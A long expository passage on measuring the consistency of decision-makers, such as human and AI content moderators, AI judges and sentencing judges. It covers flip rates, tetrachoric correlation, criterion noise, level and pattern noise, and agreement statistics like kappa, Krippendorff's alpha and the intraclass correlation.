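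Take two moderators with the same repeat correlation, 0.8. One removes half of all posts and the other removes 5%. Assume that readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the first moderator's threshold is at 0. Its second reading is 0.8 times its first, plus 0.6 times an independent bell-curve variable z. On a plot of the first reading against z, the cloud of points is equally dense in every direction, so a wedge with its tip at the centre contains a share of the points equal to its share of the full circle. The first answer changes at one line through the centre and the second answer at another, and the angle between the lines has a cosine of 0.8, which makes it 36.9 degrees. The two answers differ in the pair of opposite wedges between the lines. Together these cover 73.7 of the 360 degrees, or 20.5%. In general, for a decider that responds to half of all cases,

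flip rate = arccos(r) / π

*Number of Sign Changes* (2019) derives the same formula algebraically. The chance of a positive reading followed by a negative one is 1/4 − arcsin(r)/(2π). The reverse order is equally likely, so the total chance of a sign change is arccos(r)/π.

The second moderator's threshold is at 1.645, so the lines no longer cross at the centre and the shortcut doesn't apply. Numerical integration gives a 2.48% chance that a post is removed on both passes. Each pass removes 5% of posts, so 2.52% are removed only the first time and another 2.52% only the second time, which makes the flip rate about 5%.

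| | Removes half of posts | Removes 5% of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Removed on both passes | 40% | 2.5% |
| Kept on both passes | 40% | 92.5% |
| Flip rate | 20% | 5% |
| Flip rate if every answer were random | 50% | 9.5% |
| First-pass removals that the second pass reverses | 20% | 50% |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The second moderator's flip rate is a quarter of the first's, mainly because it leaves nearly everything up and most posts are nowhere near its threshold. Its removals are less steady than that rate suggests, since half of the people whose posts it removed would have kept them on another run.

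The tetrachoric correlation in the last row of the table corrects for this. It assumes that the yes-or-no answers come from two hidden bell-curve variables, each cut at a threshold, as the manual page for Stata's *tetrachoric* command explains. The response rates determine the thresholds, and the software then finds the correlation that would produce the observed number of double removals. It recovers 0.8 for both moderators. Cohen's kappa, the better-known correction for chance agreement, gives 0.59 for the first and 0.47 for the second.

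An old approximation, simple enough for a spreadsheet, puts the correlation at roughly cos(π / (1 + √ω)), where ω is the product of the two counts of matching answers divided by the product of the two counts of changed answers. This gives 0.80 for the first moderator but 0.90 for the second, so it overstates the correlation for deciders that rarely respond. *Inferential Methods for the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient* (2005) offers a more accurate approximation, with a confidence interval and a formula for the sample size.

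Rare responses also make the estimate less precise. With 1,000 posts shown twice, the standard error is about 0.02 for the moderator that removes half and 0.05 for the one that removes 5%. The second moderator would need roughly four times as many posts to match the first one's precision. In a test of 200 posts, it would remove about ten each time, with five removed both times, so a couple of posts could change the conclusion about its coherence.

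The repeat correlation also depends on the test cases. If they are all blatant threats and harmless recipes, almost any moderator will have a high correlation, because the differences between posts are much larger than the moderator's error. Comparisons between deciders should therefore use the same cases, including many near the threshold.

### How repeats limit agreement with any reference

If two passes answer a yes-or-no question differently, one of them must be wrong. A decider's average error rate against any fixed set of labels is therefore at least half its flip rate. The moderator that flips on 20% of posts must get at least 10% wrong on average. If the readings follow bell curves, that minimum rises to about 15%, so the moderator can agree with even the most favourable labels on at most about 85% of posts.

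The same limit applies to the underlying readings. Fresh error is unrelated to any reference, so it can only weaken the correlation between the readings and a reference, which can't exceed √r. For r = 0.8, the cap is 0.89. If the reference comes from a panel with its own random error, the cap is lower. *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (Uebersax, 1989) develops methods of this kind for yes-or-no ratings. Depending on how the raters reach their decisions, agreement data give either a direct estimate of accuracy or an upper bound on it.

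An auditor can use this to tell apart the two explanations of moderator C, whose d' of 0.98 is half of A's. Dividing d' by √r, with r measured separately among the rule-breaking and the harmless posts, gives the d' that C would have without its random error. If r is 0.25 in both groups, the result is 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96, so C's stable ordering is as good as A's and random error accounts for the whole gap. If r is 0.9 in both groups, the result is 1.03, and almost all of the gap remains.

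C removes half of the 200 rule-breaking posts, so the arccos formula applies. On a second pass, C's answer changes on about 84 of them if r is 0.25 and about 29 if r is 0.9.

Faulty labels could also explain the remaining gap, so the auditor still has to read a sample of the posts where C consistently disagrees with the labels.

High repeatability makes accuracy possible but doesn't guarantee it. In *Reliability of Ratings in an Auditory Signal‐Detection Experiment* (Nixon and Bell, 1971), four listeners rated 100 recordings on ten occasions. Listeners could be quite consistent about some recordings and still disagree with each other. AI judges, the models that grade other models' answers, can also be repeatable without being accurate. A judge that always prefers the first of two answers will be perfectly repeatable without having compared them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports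 that judges with a repeat reliability above 0.95 can have a severe bias of this kind.

### When the threshold wobbles

So far the error has been in the reading, but *Signal Detection With Criterion Noise* (Benjamin, Diaz and Wee, 2009) questions the usual assumption that the threshold stays still. People in detection experiments tend to give the same answer in longer runs than chance would produce, which could happen if their thresholds drift. People also told old words from new ones better with yes-or-no answers than with a four-point scale, and better with four points than with eight. Keeping several thresholds in mind may add noise, which would be a drawback of the graded responses that help an auditor draw an ROC curve.

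The effect on d' is easy to work out. Let the readings in each group have a variance of 1 and let the threshold vary around t with a variance of σ². The decision depends on the difference between reading and threshold, and the variance of that difference is 1 + σ². So

z(H) = (d' − t) / √(1 + σ²)

z(F) = −t / √(1 + σ²)

and subtracting the second from the first gives

measured d' = d' / √(1 + σ²)

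If A's threshold began to vary randomly with a variance of 1, its measured d' would fall from 1.96 to 1.39 and its c from 0.30 to 0.21, even though it read the posts as well as before. The ratio c/d' would not change.

A threshold that varies and noisier readings can produce the same hit and false-alarm rates. *Separating Decision and Encoding Noise in Signal Detection Tasks* (Cabrera, Lu and Dosher, 2015) shows that getting a yes-or-no answer to each case twice isn't enough to tell them apart. This gives four numbers: the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, and the agreement between passes on each kind of case. But the model has five unknowns, which are the noise in the readings of each kind of case, the distance between the two kinds, and the mean and variance of the threshold. Rating each case twice on a three-point scale gives ten numbers for seven unknowns. In simulations, Cabrera and colleagues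 could then recover the threshold noise and the reading noise separately.

Benjamin and colleagues measured threshold wobble differently. Nineteen students studied a list of words and then judged sets of one, two or four words, with each set all old or all new. Averaging over more words should reduce the noise in the evidence but not the wobble, since each set gets only one decision. Without wobble, going from one word to four should have doubled discrimination, from 0.64 to 1.28. It rose only to 1.10, and the estimated contribution of wobble was well above zero in the models that allowed for it. Researchers still disagree about how much thresholds wobble. Cabrera and colleagues report that Kellen and colleagues (2012) found almost none in recognition memory, using a design that combined ratings with a choice among four items, which doesn't require a threshold.

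Most audits can leave the distinction for later, since the rule treats like cases differently either way. The timing of the variation matters more. If a threshold drifts over hours, two passes within ten minutes will share nearly the same threshold, and the repeat correlation will be too high. Running the passes on different days, with the cases in a different order, is safer.

### Repeated runs of a language model

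The simplest way to do this with a language model is to send the same request many times, at the temperature that the real system uses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of answers to 29 questions 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the majority verdict for the question, but the rate varied widely between questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on eight questions, while on another eight more than a fifth of its runs went against the majority.

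The test was deliberately hard because both answers to each question were good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. Less evenly matched answers would probably have produced fewer changes. The order of the two answers also varied between runs, so some of the dissent may be due to the order rather than chance.

Studies use "flip rate" for several different quantities. Yagubyan uses it for the share of runs that give the minority answer, which is lower than the rate at which two runs disagree. If a question splits 86 to 14, the minority share is 14%, but two runs chosen at random will disagree 24% of the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) counts cases on which three runs all agree. On MT-Bench, a test in which judges compare chatbot answers, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, was unanimous on only 61.3% of cases. When three runs are not unanimous, at least two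 of the three possible pairs disagree, so the two-run flip rate is about 26% or more. The same study found much better repeatability on a test about summaries. When judges scored summaries on several qualities, repeatability was high for coherence but very low for fluency. A single repeatability figure for a model is therefore not very informative unless the task is given.

Many developers try to avoid the problem by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely next word. This is called greedy decoding, and it can make a model look much steadier than it is. Suppose a model gives "remove" a probability of 51% on one post and 99% on another. With sampling, two runs would disagree about half of the time on the first post and about 2% of the time on the second. Greedy decoding removes both posts every time, but the first decision is still close, and a change as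 small as an extra comma may reverse it on every run.

Greedy runs aren't perfectly repeatable in practice either. Yagubyan ran each comparison ten times at temperature 0 and found less inconsistency, but still some. The likely causes are technical, such as rounding differences when a provider processes requests in batches. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three greedy runs. Its agreement with a second AI judge was much weaker, at 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. Random error in Claude's scores can explain very little of this disagreement.

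If a system exposes the probability of each answer, an auditor can find the close calls from a single run. This works less well for a model that reasons at length, because the reasoning has usually committed it to one side by the time it answers. The Reddit moderation model stayed confident even when it reversed its answers, so high confidence doesn't guarantee that a model will give the same answer again.

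### Changes that shouldn't matter

The more demanding test is to change something irrelevant, such as the wording of the instructions, the order of the options or the spelling of the post, and see whether the decision changes. Such tests detect the instability that greedy decoding hides.

Yagubyan reworded the judging instructions without changing their meaning and tried the new version on ten questions with both judges. The majority verdict changed in a quarter of the 20 comparisons. Each majority came from only 20 runs, so chance may explain some of the changes on closely balanced questions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) requires a judge to be consistent across prompt versions before it is compared with humans. This check needs no human labels, and it makes sense to do it first because a judge whose verdicts change with the wording gives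 no stable verdict to compare.

Order has a larger effect. *Reliability without Validity* cites earlier studies in which swapping the order of two answers changed between 25% and 50% of verdicts, depending on the judge. A moderation auditor can swap the order of "remove" and "keep" in the instructions, as Laubrock did with his two possible answers, or move a post elsewhere in a batch.

These tests need one more step than a plain repeat, because an irrelevant change can move the threshold without changing the ordering. Suppose a moderator removes 200 of 1,000 posts under one wording and 300 under another. The auditor should count the changes in each direction. If 100 posts go from "keep" to "remove" and none go the other way, the moderator is only stricter under the second wording. If 160 go from "keep" to "remove" and 60 go the other way, either the ordering has changed too or there is random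 error in the decisions. The tetrachoric correlation also separates strictness from ordering, because it allows each version its own threshold. Hutchinson (1993), in *Kappa muddles together two sources of disagreement*, recommends it over kappa for this reason.

### Typos and the judgment of bias

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of irrelevant edits described here. It used 3,822 short texts, each a model's response to a question that invites a stereotype. In one example, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is which of them lacked stamina. The judge classifies each response as picking the first person, the second person or neither. Picking either person counts as biased.

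Ryu and colleagues then damaged the spelling and punctuation of the texts without adding, removing or reordering content words. They compared each judge's answer on the damaged text with its own answer on the clean one, so the result doesn't depend on labels. At the intensity they consider closest to real user writing, these were the flip rates:

| Damage to the text | Gemma 4 12B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
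|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation lost | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Typos | 1.2% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| Informal spelling | 1.2% | 1.9% | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| Those three combined | 1.8% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 12.3% |
| Regional particles | 1.4% | 2.1% | 4.5% | 12.0% |

The "regional particles" are words such as "lah" and "yaar", which speakers of Singaporean and Indian English add to the ends of sentences. Llama, the oldest of the four judges, was about nine times as fragile as Gemma on text with typos. The three open models used greedy decoding, so repeating the same prompt unchanged would have shown almost no instability in them. GPT-5.4 ran on OpenAI's servers, and some of its 2% may be ordinary variation between runs.

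With typos, Llama went from "neither" to picking a person 240 times, and from picking a person to "neither" only twice. Random error alone can't easily explain this, because Llama answered "neither" in 55% of cases on clean text, so nearly as many verdicts could have changed in the other direction. Typos mostly lowered Llama's threshold for finding bias. They also disturbed its reading of the texts, since a sizeable minority of its flips went from one person to the other. The imbalance was smaller in the steadier judges, at 112 to 20 for Qwen, 31 to 9 for Gemma and 30 to 24 for GPT-5.4.

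Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must take in the whole text to reach a neutral verdict but can pick a side from one surviving fragment. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The result itself seems solid for the fragile judges. The texts come from only 42 questions with different names filled in, but under combined damage Llama's imbalance ran in the same direction in 41 of them and was tied in the other. Llama's flip rate also stayed between 10.9% and 12.4% across new random draws of the damage.

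These results call for caution because nobody checked with human readers that the damaged texts kept their meaning, and people's real spelling mistakes may differ from simulated ones. Still, a moderator that behaved like Llama would be stricter with people who type carelessly, and an audit that used only cleanly typed test cases would not detect this.

### Making the case worse

Coherence also requires that a more serious case never gets more lenient treatment. To test this, an auditor can write a second version of a post that is worse in one respect, for example by adding a time and place to a vague threat, and check whether the moderator removes the original but keeps the worse version. The auditor doesn't need full labels for this, because they only have to know which version is more serious, not where the line should be. They do have to choose the change carefully, because a detail meant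 to make a threat more alarming can instead make it obvious that the post is quoting a film.

Some reversals will happen by chance. In the earlier example with a threshold of 5, a moderator whose error has a standard deviation of 1 removes a post at 5 half of the time and keeps a post at 6 about 16% of the time, so it will remove the milder post and keep the worse one in about 8% of such pairs. With a standard deviation of 3, this rises to about 18%. Pairs far from the threshold almost never reverse while the error is small, so the auditor should build most pairs from posts near the threshold.

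Running each pair several times shows what kind of fault caused a reversal. If the reversal appears in only some runs, random error is the likely cause. If the moderator reliably keeps the worse version, it is applying a different ordering, and the added detail is a good clue to that ordering.

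## Comparing several deciders on the same cases

Showing one moderator the same posts twice can reveal random error, but to find out whether others would rank the posts in the same order, an auditor must give several deciders the same cases. In the best-known experiments of this kind, researchers asked judges to sentence the same offenders.

### Two sentencing experiments

In the spring of 1974, 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same defendants on paper. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, sent them five files a week for six weeks. Each file was a presentence report, in which a probation officer describes the crime and the offender. Twenty of the 30 were real reports, with names and places changed, chosen to represent the courts' ordinary work. The sentences varied widely:

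| Offence in the file | Harshest sentence | Median sentence | Mildest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years and a $65,000 fine | 10 years and a $50,000 fine | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years and a $5,000 fine | 10 years | 5 years |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years | 3 years | 4 years' probation |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

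In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. Leaving out the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case still left the judges split over prison in 12 cases, so a few eccentrics don't explain the disagreement.

To check whether some judges are simply tough and others soft, Partridge and Eldridge ranked the sentences in each of the 13 cases with the most complete data, from 1 for the harshest to 50 for the mildest. Only two judges were consistently harsh, and only one was consistently lenient. Judge 33 had an average rank of 27, but gave the second harshest sentence in one case and the mildest in another. Of the 29 judges with averages close to the middle, 26 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten mildest in at least one other.

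A rough estimate from the published averages is that differences between the judges' average ranks account for about 17% of the variance in ranks. Chance alone would produce about 8%, since 13 random ranks don't average out completely. Some judges were generally stricter than others, but most of the disagreement had another source. Judges with more years on the bench disagreed about as much as newer ones, so inexperience doesn't explain it.

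Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, report a survey of federal judges across the country. In the autumn of 1979, interviewers spent about 90 minutes with each of 264 judges and asked them to sentence 16 imaginary offenders. The main analysis covers 208 of these judges. Each description gave seven facts, including whether the crime was bank robbery or fraud, how much money was involved and whether the offender had a record. The judges could combine prison, supervision and a fine as they liked. They were told to give the time the offender should actually serve, so they didn't have to guess about parole.

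All the judges chose prison in only three of the 16 cases, according to UChicago News. Clancy and colleagues divided the variance in the sentences into three parts:

| Decision | Differences between cases | Differences between judges' averages | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison or no prison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
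| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The first column shows how much the sentence depended on the case, and the second shows how much it depended on the judge's general harshness. The last column includes variation from judges being harsh on some kinds of case and mild on others. The length of supervision depended almost entirely on who the judge was.

### The doubt about hypothetical cases

Nobody went to prison because of these sentences, so the judges may have been careless. Partridge and Eldridge thought this was a more serious weakness in their method than the fact that the judges never met the defendants. A few judges gave sentences that the law did not allow. To see whether carelessness had inflated the disagreement, Partridge and Eldridge looked separately at eight cases involving familiar crimes and at the 32 judges with more than five years' experience, who could draw on many real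 sentences they had given. The spread was about the same as in the full study. Norris mentions the same worry about the 1974 study but still finds its results informative.

The 1979 survey is more open to this doubt, because it gave the judges seven facts, far fewer than a real file contains. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement might disappear if the judges knew more, but they cite earlier research which found that people who set sentences or grant parole rely on only about five factors. Later in the interview, they also asked the judges how much each fact should matter. The answers closely matched the sentences, with some correlations above 0.9, so the judges were probably not answering at random.

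Better evidence comes from an examination for would-be judges in Poland. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, studied the judgments that 232 candidates wrote on the same criminal case. The candidates had six and a half hours and a court file of more than 100 pages, and their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Careless answers to short case descriptions can't explain that spread. However, the candidates were at the start of their careers, and each judged only one case, so the results don't show whether the harsh ones would have been harsh in every case.

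BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes a study in which judges voting on the same real cases often broke the order of strictness. A usually lenient judge sometimes voted for the tougher outcome when a usually stricter colleague did not. These exceptions tended to cancel out, so the judges who voted for a tough sentence were still stricter on average. This fits the pattern Partridge and Eldridge found in a paper exercise, although it doesn't confirm their percentages.

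### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise*, the book that distinguishes level, pattern and occasion noise, also gives a way to measure them. System noise is the spread of the decisions that different judges make on the same case, averaged over cases. Its square splits into two parts:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise comes from differences in the judges' averages, and pattern noise is whatever remains. The example uses three judges and three cases, with sentences given in years.

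| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Judge 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Judge 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Case average | 4 | 4.67 | 5.33 | 4.67 |

The variances of the three sentences in each case are 2.67, 0.89 and 6.22, so the system variance is their average, 3.26. The level variance is the variance of the judges' own averages (4, 6 and 4), which is 0.89. The difference, 2.37, is the pattern variance. The square roots give the noise in years, which is 1.81 for system noise, 0.94 for level noise and 1.54 for pattern noise.

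Judges 1 and 2 order the cases identically, and their sentences always differ by two years. If they were the only judges, there would be no pattern noise. Judge 3 is as harsh as Judge 1 on average but orders the cases in reverse, which produces all the pattern noise. An auditor who compared only averages would think Judges 1 and 3 were the most alike.

The same calculation works on the 1979 survey, for which Clancy and colleagues report a prison-term sum of squares of 23,916 for judges and 37,985 for the remainder. Dividing each by the 3,328 sentences (208 judges times 16 cases) gives a level variance of 7.2 and a pattern variance of 11.4. Level noise was therefore 2.7 years, pattern noise 3.4 years and system noise 4.3 years, against an average sentence of seven years. Level noise made up 39% of the system variance, compared with 17% in the 1974 ranks, although ranks and years aren't strictly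 comparable.

*Noise* gives lower figures for the same survey, with 2.4 years each for level and pattern noise and 3.4 years for system noise. It assumes that about 11% of the variance came from particular combinations of case facts, which would affect all judges alike, and so counts that share as variance between cases instead of between judges. The published analysis doesn't seem to support this. It reports a sum of squares of 49,735 and a mean square of 3,316 for cases, which implies 15 degrees of freedom. With 16 cases there are only 15 independent differences between case averages, so the cases' share already includes every such combination. The higher figures are therefore probably right, which would make pattern noise larger than level noise.

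With few cases, some pattern noise gets counted as level noise. A judge whose quirks happen to raise more sentences than they lower will look harsh, even if the quirks would balance out over more cases. In the 1979 survey, correcting for this lowers the estimate of level noise only slightly, from 2.7 to 2.5 years, because each judge's average covers 16 cases. With three cases, the correction can reduce the estimate to zero, as it does for the three judges in the table.

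Pattern noise has two sources of its own:

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The stable part of the pattern variance is divergence, and the occasion part is random error. Separating them requires repeated judgments of the same cases. If each judge sentences each case twice, half the average squared difference between the two sentences estimates the occasion variance. For example, if the average squared difference were 8 in a survey with a pattern variance of 11.4, the occasion variance would be 4 and the stable part 7.4.

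Clancy and colleagues asked judges about each case only once, but much of the pattern noise in their results was probably stable, with some judges taking fraud more seriously than others did. Differences in how judges reacted to the type of crime, robbery or fraud, accounted for 11.7% of all the variance in prison terms, and differences in how they reacted to the offender's record accounted for 4.8%. If the judges had varied at random, each such comparison would have accounted for a small and roughly equal share. The comparisons that Clancy and colleagues did not list separately average about 1.2%.

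Level noise can also arise when judges agree about how serious a crime is but disagree about how harsh a sentence is. One judge might think six months in prison much worse than two years of supervision, while another thinks them about equal. Clancy and colleagues asked the judges to rate the severity of various sentences and used the answers to build a combined severity scale for each judge. On these scales, differences between judges' averages accounted for 65% of the variance and the cases for only 20%. AI graders may likewise use a 1-to-10 scale differently, so that one grader's 7 means the same as another's 5.

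When decisions are yes or no, a difference in strictness can show up in the formula as a difference in ordering. Suppose one judge imprisons only the most serious of three offenders, and a stricter judge imprisons the two most serious. They rank the offenders the same way and differ only in how strict their threshold is. But with prison counted as 1 and no prison as 0, the formula gives a level variance of 0.028 and a pattern variance of 0.056, so two thirds of the noise appears as a difference in ordering that doesn't exist. This happens because a stricter threshold changes only the decisions on cases that fall between the two thresholds, rather than adding the same amount to every case.

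This probably explains part of the 53% in the first row of the survey table. For yes-or-no decisions, an auditor should instead check whether one decider restricts every case the other restricts, or fit a model that puts the cases and thresholds on a hidden scale, such as the tetrachoric correlation or a Rasch model.

### When a difference is a policy

Some psychologists object to the word "noise" because it suggests something meaningless. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, argue that stable pattern noise is often a policy that reflects the judge's values, training and experience. Judges whose policies differ may have an honest difference of opinion that deserves a hearing. Partridge and Eldridge made a similar point in 1974, writing that each judge might have a rational and consistent explanation for all 13 sentences.

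Social judgment theory, the tradition that Doherty and colleagues work in, has its own way of separating policy from error. A researcher shows someone many cases and fits a formula that predicts the person's judgments from the facts of each case. The part that the formula predicts is the policy, and the rest is inconsistency. For two people who judge the same cases, the correlation between their judgments is then approximately

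r ≈ G × R₁ × R₂

R₁ and R₂ are the correlations between each person's judgments and the predictions of that person's own formula, and G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. If two people have identical policies (G = 1) but each follows theirs with a consistency of 0.7, their judgments will correlate at 0.49. Two people who follow their policies with perfect consistency, but whose policies correlate at 0.49, will agree exactly as much, though they need to discuss the rule, whereas the first pair needs help with consistency.

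In a study that Doherty and colleagues describe, 16 managers of insurance agencies judged job applicants from 200 files. The consistency of their judgments ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Even if the two least consistent managers had agreed exactly on what makes a good applicant, their judgments would have correlated at only about 0.2. These figures may exaggerate the random error, because if the formula used to measure consistency leaves out something a manager cares about, its effect is counted as inconsistency. Repeating some cases measures random error more directly.

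The formulas seem to capture real policies. In another study, 40 accounting students rated 160 imaginary job offers, and researchers worked out how much weight each student gave to 19 features of a job. Eleven of the students later tried to pick out their own weights from all 40 sets. Seven chose correctly, whereas guessing would rarely produce even two correct picks.

People are bad at describing their own policies. In a study where 40 university staff proposed salaries for a set of colleagues, a formula fitted to each person's decisions predicted that person's further decisions better than the weights they said they used. This was true for all 40. An auditor should therefore infer a decider's policy from its decisions and not from its explanations, including the rules that a language model cites.

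Doherty and colleagues are right that a steady difference between deciders is not an accident, and calling it noise can hide a disagreement worth discussing. But a defendant who gets five extra years because of the judge's policy on fraud is no better off than one who gets them because the judge had a bad night. Courts and platforms promise to apply one rule, and a private policy breaks that promise however thoughtful it is. The distinction between policy and noise matters most for the remedy, because settling a difference in policy requires deciding what the rule should be. Clancy and colleagues saw sentencing guidelines as a replacement for the unwritten guidelines that each judge already followed.

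### Cohen's kappa and its paradoxes

Most audits of yes-or-no decisions report agreement, and many adjust it for chance. Cohen's kappa is the usual adjustment:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two deciders would reach if each kept its own response rate but chose cases at random.

Suppose moderator B removes every post that A removes, plus 150 more:

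| | B removes | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A removes** | 230 | 0 |
| **A keeps** | 150 | 620 |

They agree on 850 of the 1,000 posts, or 85%. By chance they would both remove 0.23 × 0.38 of the posts and both keep 0.77 × 0.62, which adds up to 56%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.66. This is the highest kappa that moderators with these removal rates can reach, and the table is exactly what a shared ordering with two thresholds would produce. The two moderators may therefore differ only in where they set the threshold, though many readers would call a kappa of 0.66 moderate or fairly good agreement and look for other differences between them.

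Three other pairs of moderators could also agree on 85% of posts:

| | A and B | A and C | Equal rates, many removals | Equal rates, few removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both remove | 230 | 155 | 425 | 25 |
| Only the first removes | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Only the second removes | 150 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Both keep | 620 | 695 | 425 | 825 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 56% | 65% | 50% | 82% |
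| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The last two columns show the effect of prevalence, meaning how common removals are. Each pair disagrees on 150 posts, but kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.17 when removals become rare, because two moderators who keep nearly everything would agree most of the time by chance. The low value is still a warning sign, because the last pair agreed on only 25 removals, while each moderator removed 75 posts that the other kept. But an auditor can't directly compare kappas from a spam queue and a general feed.

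The first two columns show the effect of strictness. A and C remove the same number of posts but often choose different ones, so they order the posts differently. A and B differ only in strictness, but their kappa is higher than that of A and C. Unequal removal rates lower chance agreement, which raises kappa when the observed agreement stays the same. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described this effect as a paradox in *High agreement but low kappa*.

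Kappa therefore depends on how common removals are, how far the two thresholds differ, and how well the two orderings match. The tetrachoric correlation, which allows for different thresholds, is about 0.81 for A and C and 1, the maximum, for A and B. An audit report should also give the two off-diagonal counts, which are 0 and 150 for A and B but 75 and 75 for A and C.

### Alpha and the intraclass correlation

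Kappa in its basic form compares two deciders that both judged every case. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of deciders, even if each of them saw only some of the cases, which makes it convenient for large moderation teams. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For scores, the auditor can count a gap between 2 and 9 as a larger disagreement than a gap between 2 and 3. Expected disagreement is the average disagreement between pairs of ratings drawn at random from the pool of all ratings. Because the pool ignores who gave each rating, alpha does not adjust for each decider's own response rate, so it in effect counts a difference in strictness as disagreement.

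This hardly matters for A and B, because alpha is 0.65 and kappa is 0.66, but it matters a great deal in extreme cases. Suppose one moderator removes 100 of 1,000 posts and another removes those 100 plus 800 more. They agree on only 20% of posts, although they could order the posts identically. Kappa is 0.02, which looks like no relationship, and alpha is −0.60, which looks like opposition. Both values correctly measure whether the moderators can stand in for each other, but they don't measure whether the moderators order the posts the same way.

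For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation allows a cleaner choice. It has two main forms, which use the same variances as the noise calculation:

consistency = case variance / (case variance + pattern variance)

absolute agreement = case variance / (case variance + level variance + pattern variance)

The consistency form excludes level noise, so a decider that adds two points to every score does not lower it. The absolute-agreement form counts that difference as error. For Judges 1 and 2 in the three-case example, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.67, and the gap is entirely due to strictness. For the prison terms in the 1979 survey, the values are about 0.57 and 0.45. Adjusting every judge's average to the same level would therefore have reduced the disagreement somewhat but left most of it in place.

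Reporting the reliability of the average of all the raters, instead of that of a single rater, makes the intraclass correlation look better than it should. In the 1979 survey, a panel of ten judges would have had a consistency of about 0.93, but a defendant normally faces only one judge. Testing on too many obvious cases also inflates the intraclass correlation, just as it inflates the repeat correlation.

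Each measure suits a different question:

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How often would another decider have changed the outcome? | Raw agreement, with the number of changes in each direction |
| Do two deciders agree more often than their own response rates would produce by chance? | Cohen's kappa |
| Can deciders replace one another, counting differences in strictness as errors? | Krippendorff's alpha; for scores, also the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation |
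| Do deciders score cases alike once differences in their averages are set aside? | Intraclass correlation for consistency |
| Do yes-or-no deciders share an ordering despite different thresholds? | Tetrachoric correlation |
| How large are the differences in strictness and in ordering, in the units of the decision? | Level noise and pattern noise |

None of these measures shows who is right, and models that learned from similar data may share mistakes.

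### Cases with more than one defensible answer

All of these coefficients count different answers as disagreement, but sometimes a rule allows more than one answer. A policy against personal attacks may leave open whether a sarcastic joke about a politician counts as one. If a rater finds both answers acceptable but has to choose one, the record won't show that the other was also acceptable.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI judges are tested when more than one rating is reasonable. Developers usually compare each judge's ratings with human ones and keep the judge that agrees with people most often. But people and models may choose differently among reasonable answers, so a judge can get a lower score for an answer that is also reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a response set, which is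 every answer they consider defensible. Across 11 rating tasks, they found that the usual method could lead developers to choose a judge that performed up to about 30% worse than the one they would have chosen with response sets.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 posts are clear and 200 could reasonably be kept or removed. On the unclear posts, the human raters chose "keep" 150 times and "remove" 50 times. Model X decides every clear post correctly and removes all the unclear ones, so it agrees with the humans on 850 posts. Model Y gets 100 of the clear posts wrong and keeps all the unclear ones, so it also agrees on 850. Scoring with response sets accepts either answer on the unclear posts, so X scores 100% and Y scores 90% because of its 100 indefensible answers.

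An auditor should still report that X is strict, since it removes posts whenever the rule leaves the decision open. The platform may or may not want this strictness, but it is not a failure to understand the rule. An auditor who grouped it with Y's mistakes would recommend the wrong fix.

Collecting more human ratings doesn't show whether a rule leaves the answer open if each rater still has to pick one answer. Suppose 70% of raters choose "keep" and 30% choose "remove". Everyone may find both answers acceptable, with most leaning towards keeping the post, or each group may think the other is plainly wrong. The percentages are the same in both situations, but the rule leaves the answer open only in the first. The same limit applies to comparing a model with the full distribution of human answers, as *Rethinking Ground Truth* proposes for questions on which annotators differ.

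Response sets make any decider look perfect if the rater accepts every answer, so an auditor should include some clear cases to catch such raters. Response sets also don't measure coherence. If X removed half of the unclear posts at random and kept the rest, each decision would still be defensible, but two people who posted the same joke could get different treatment. An auditor would find this inconsistency only by showing X the same posts again.

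## Strict and lenient AI graders

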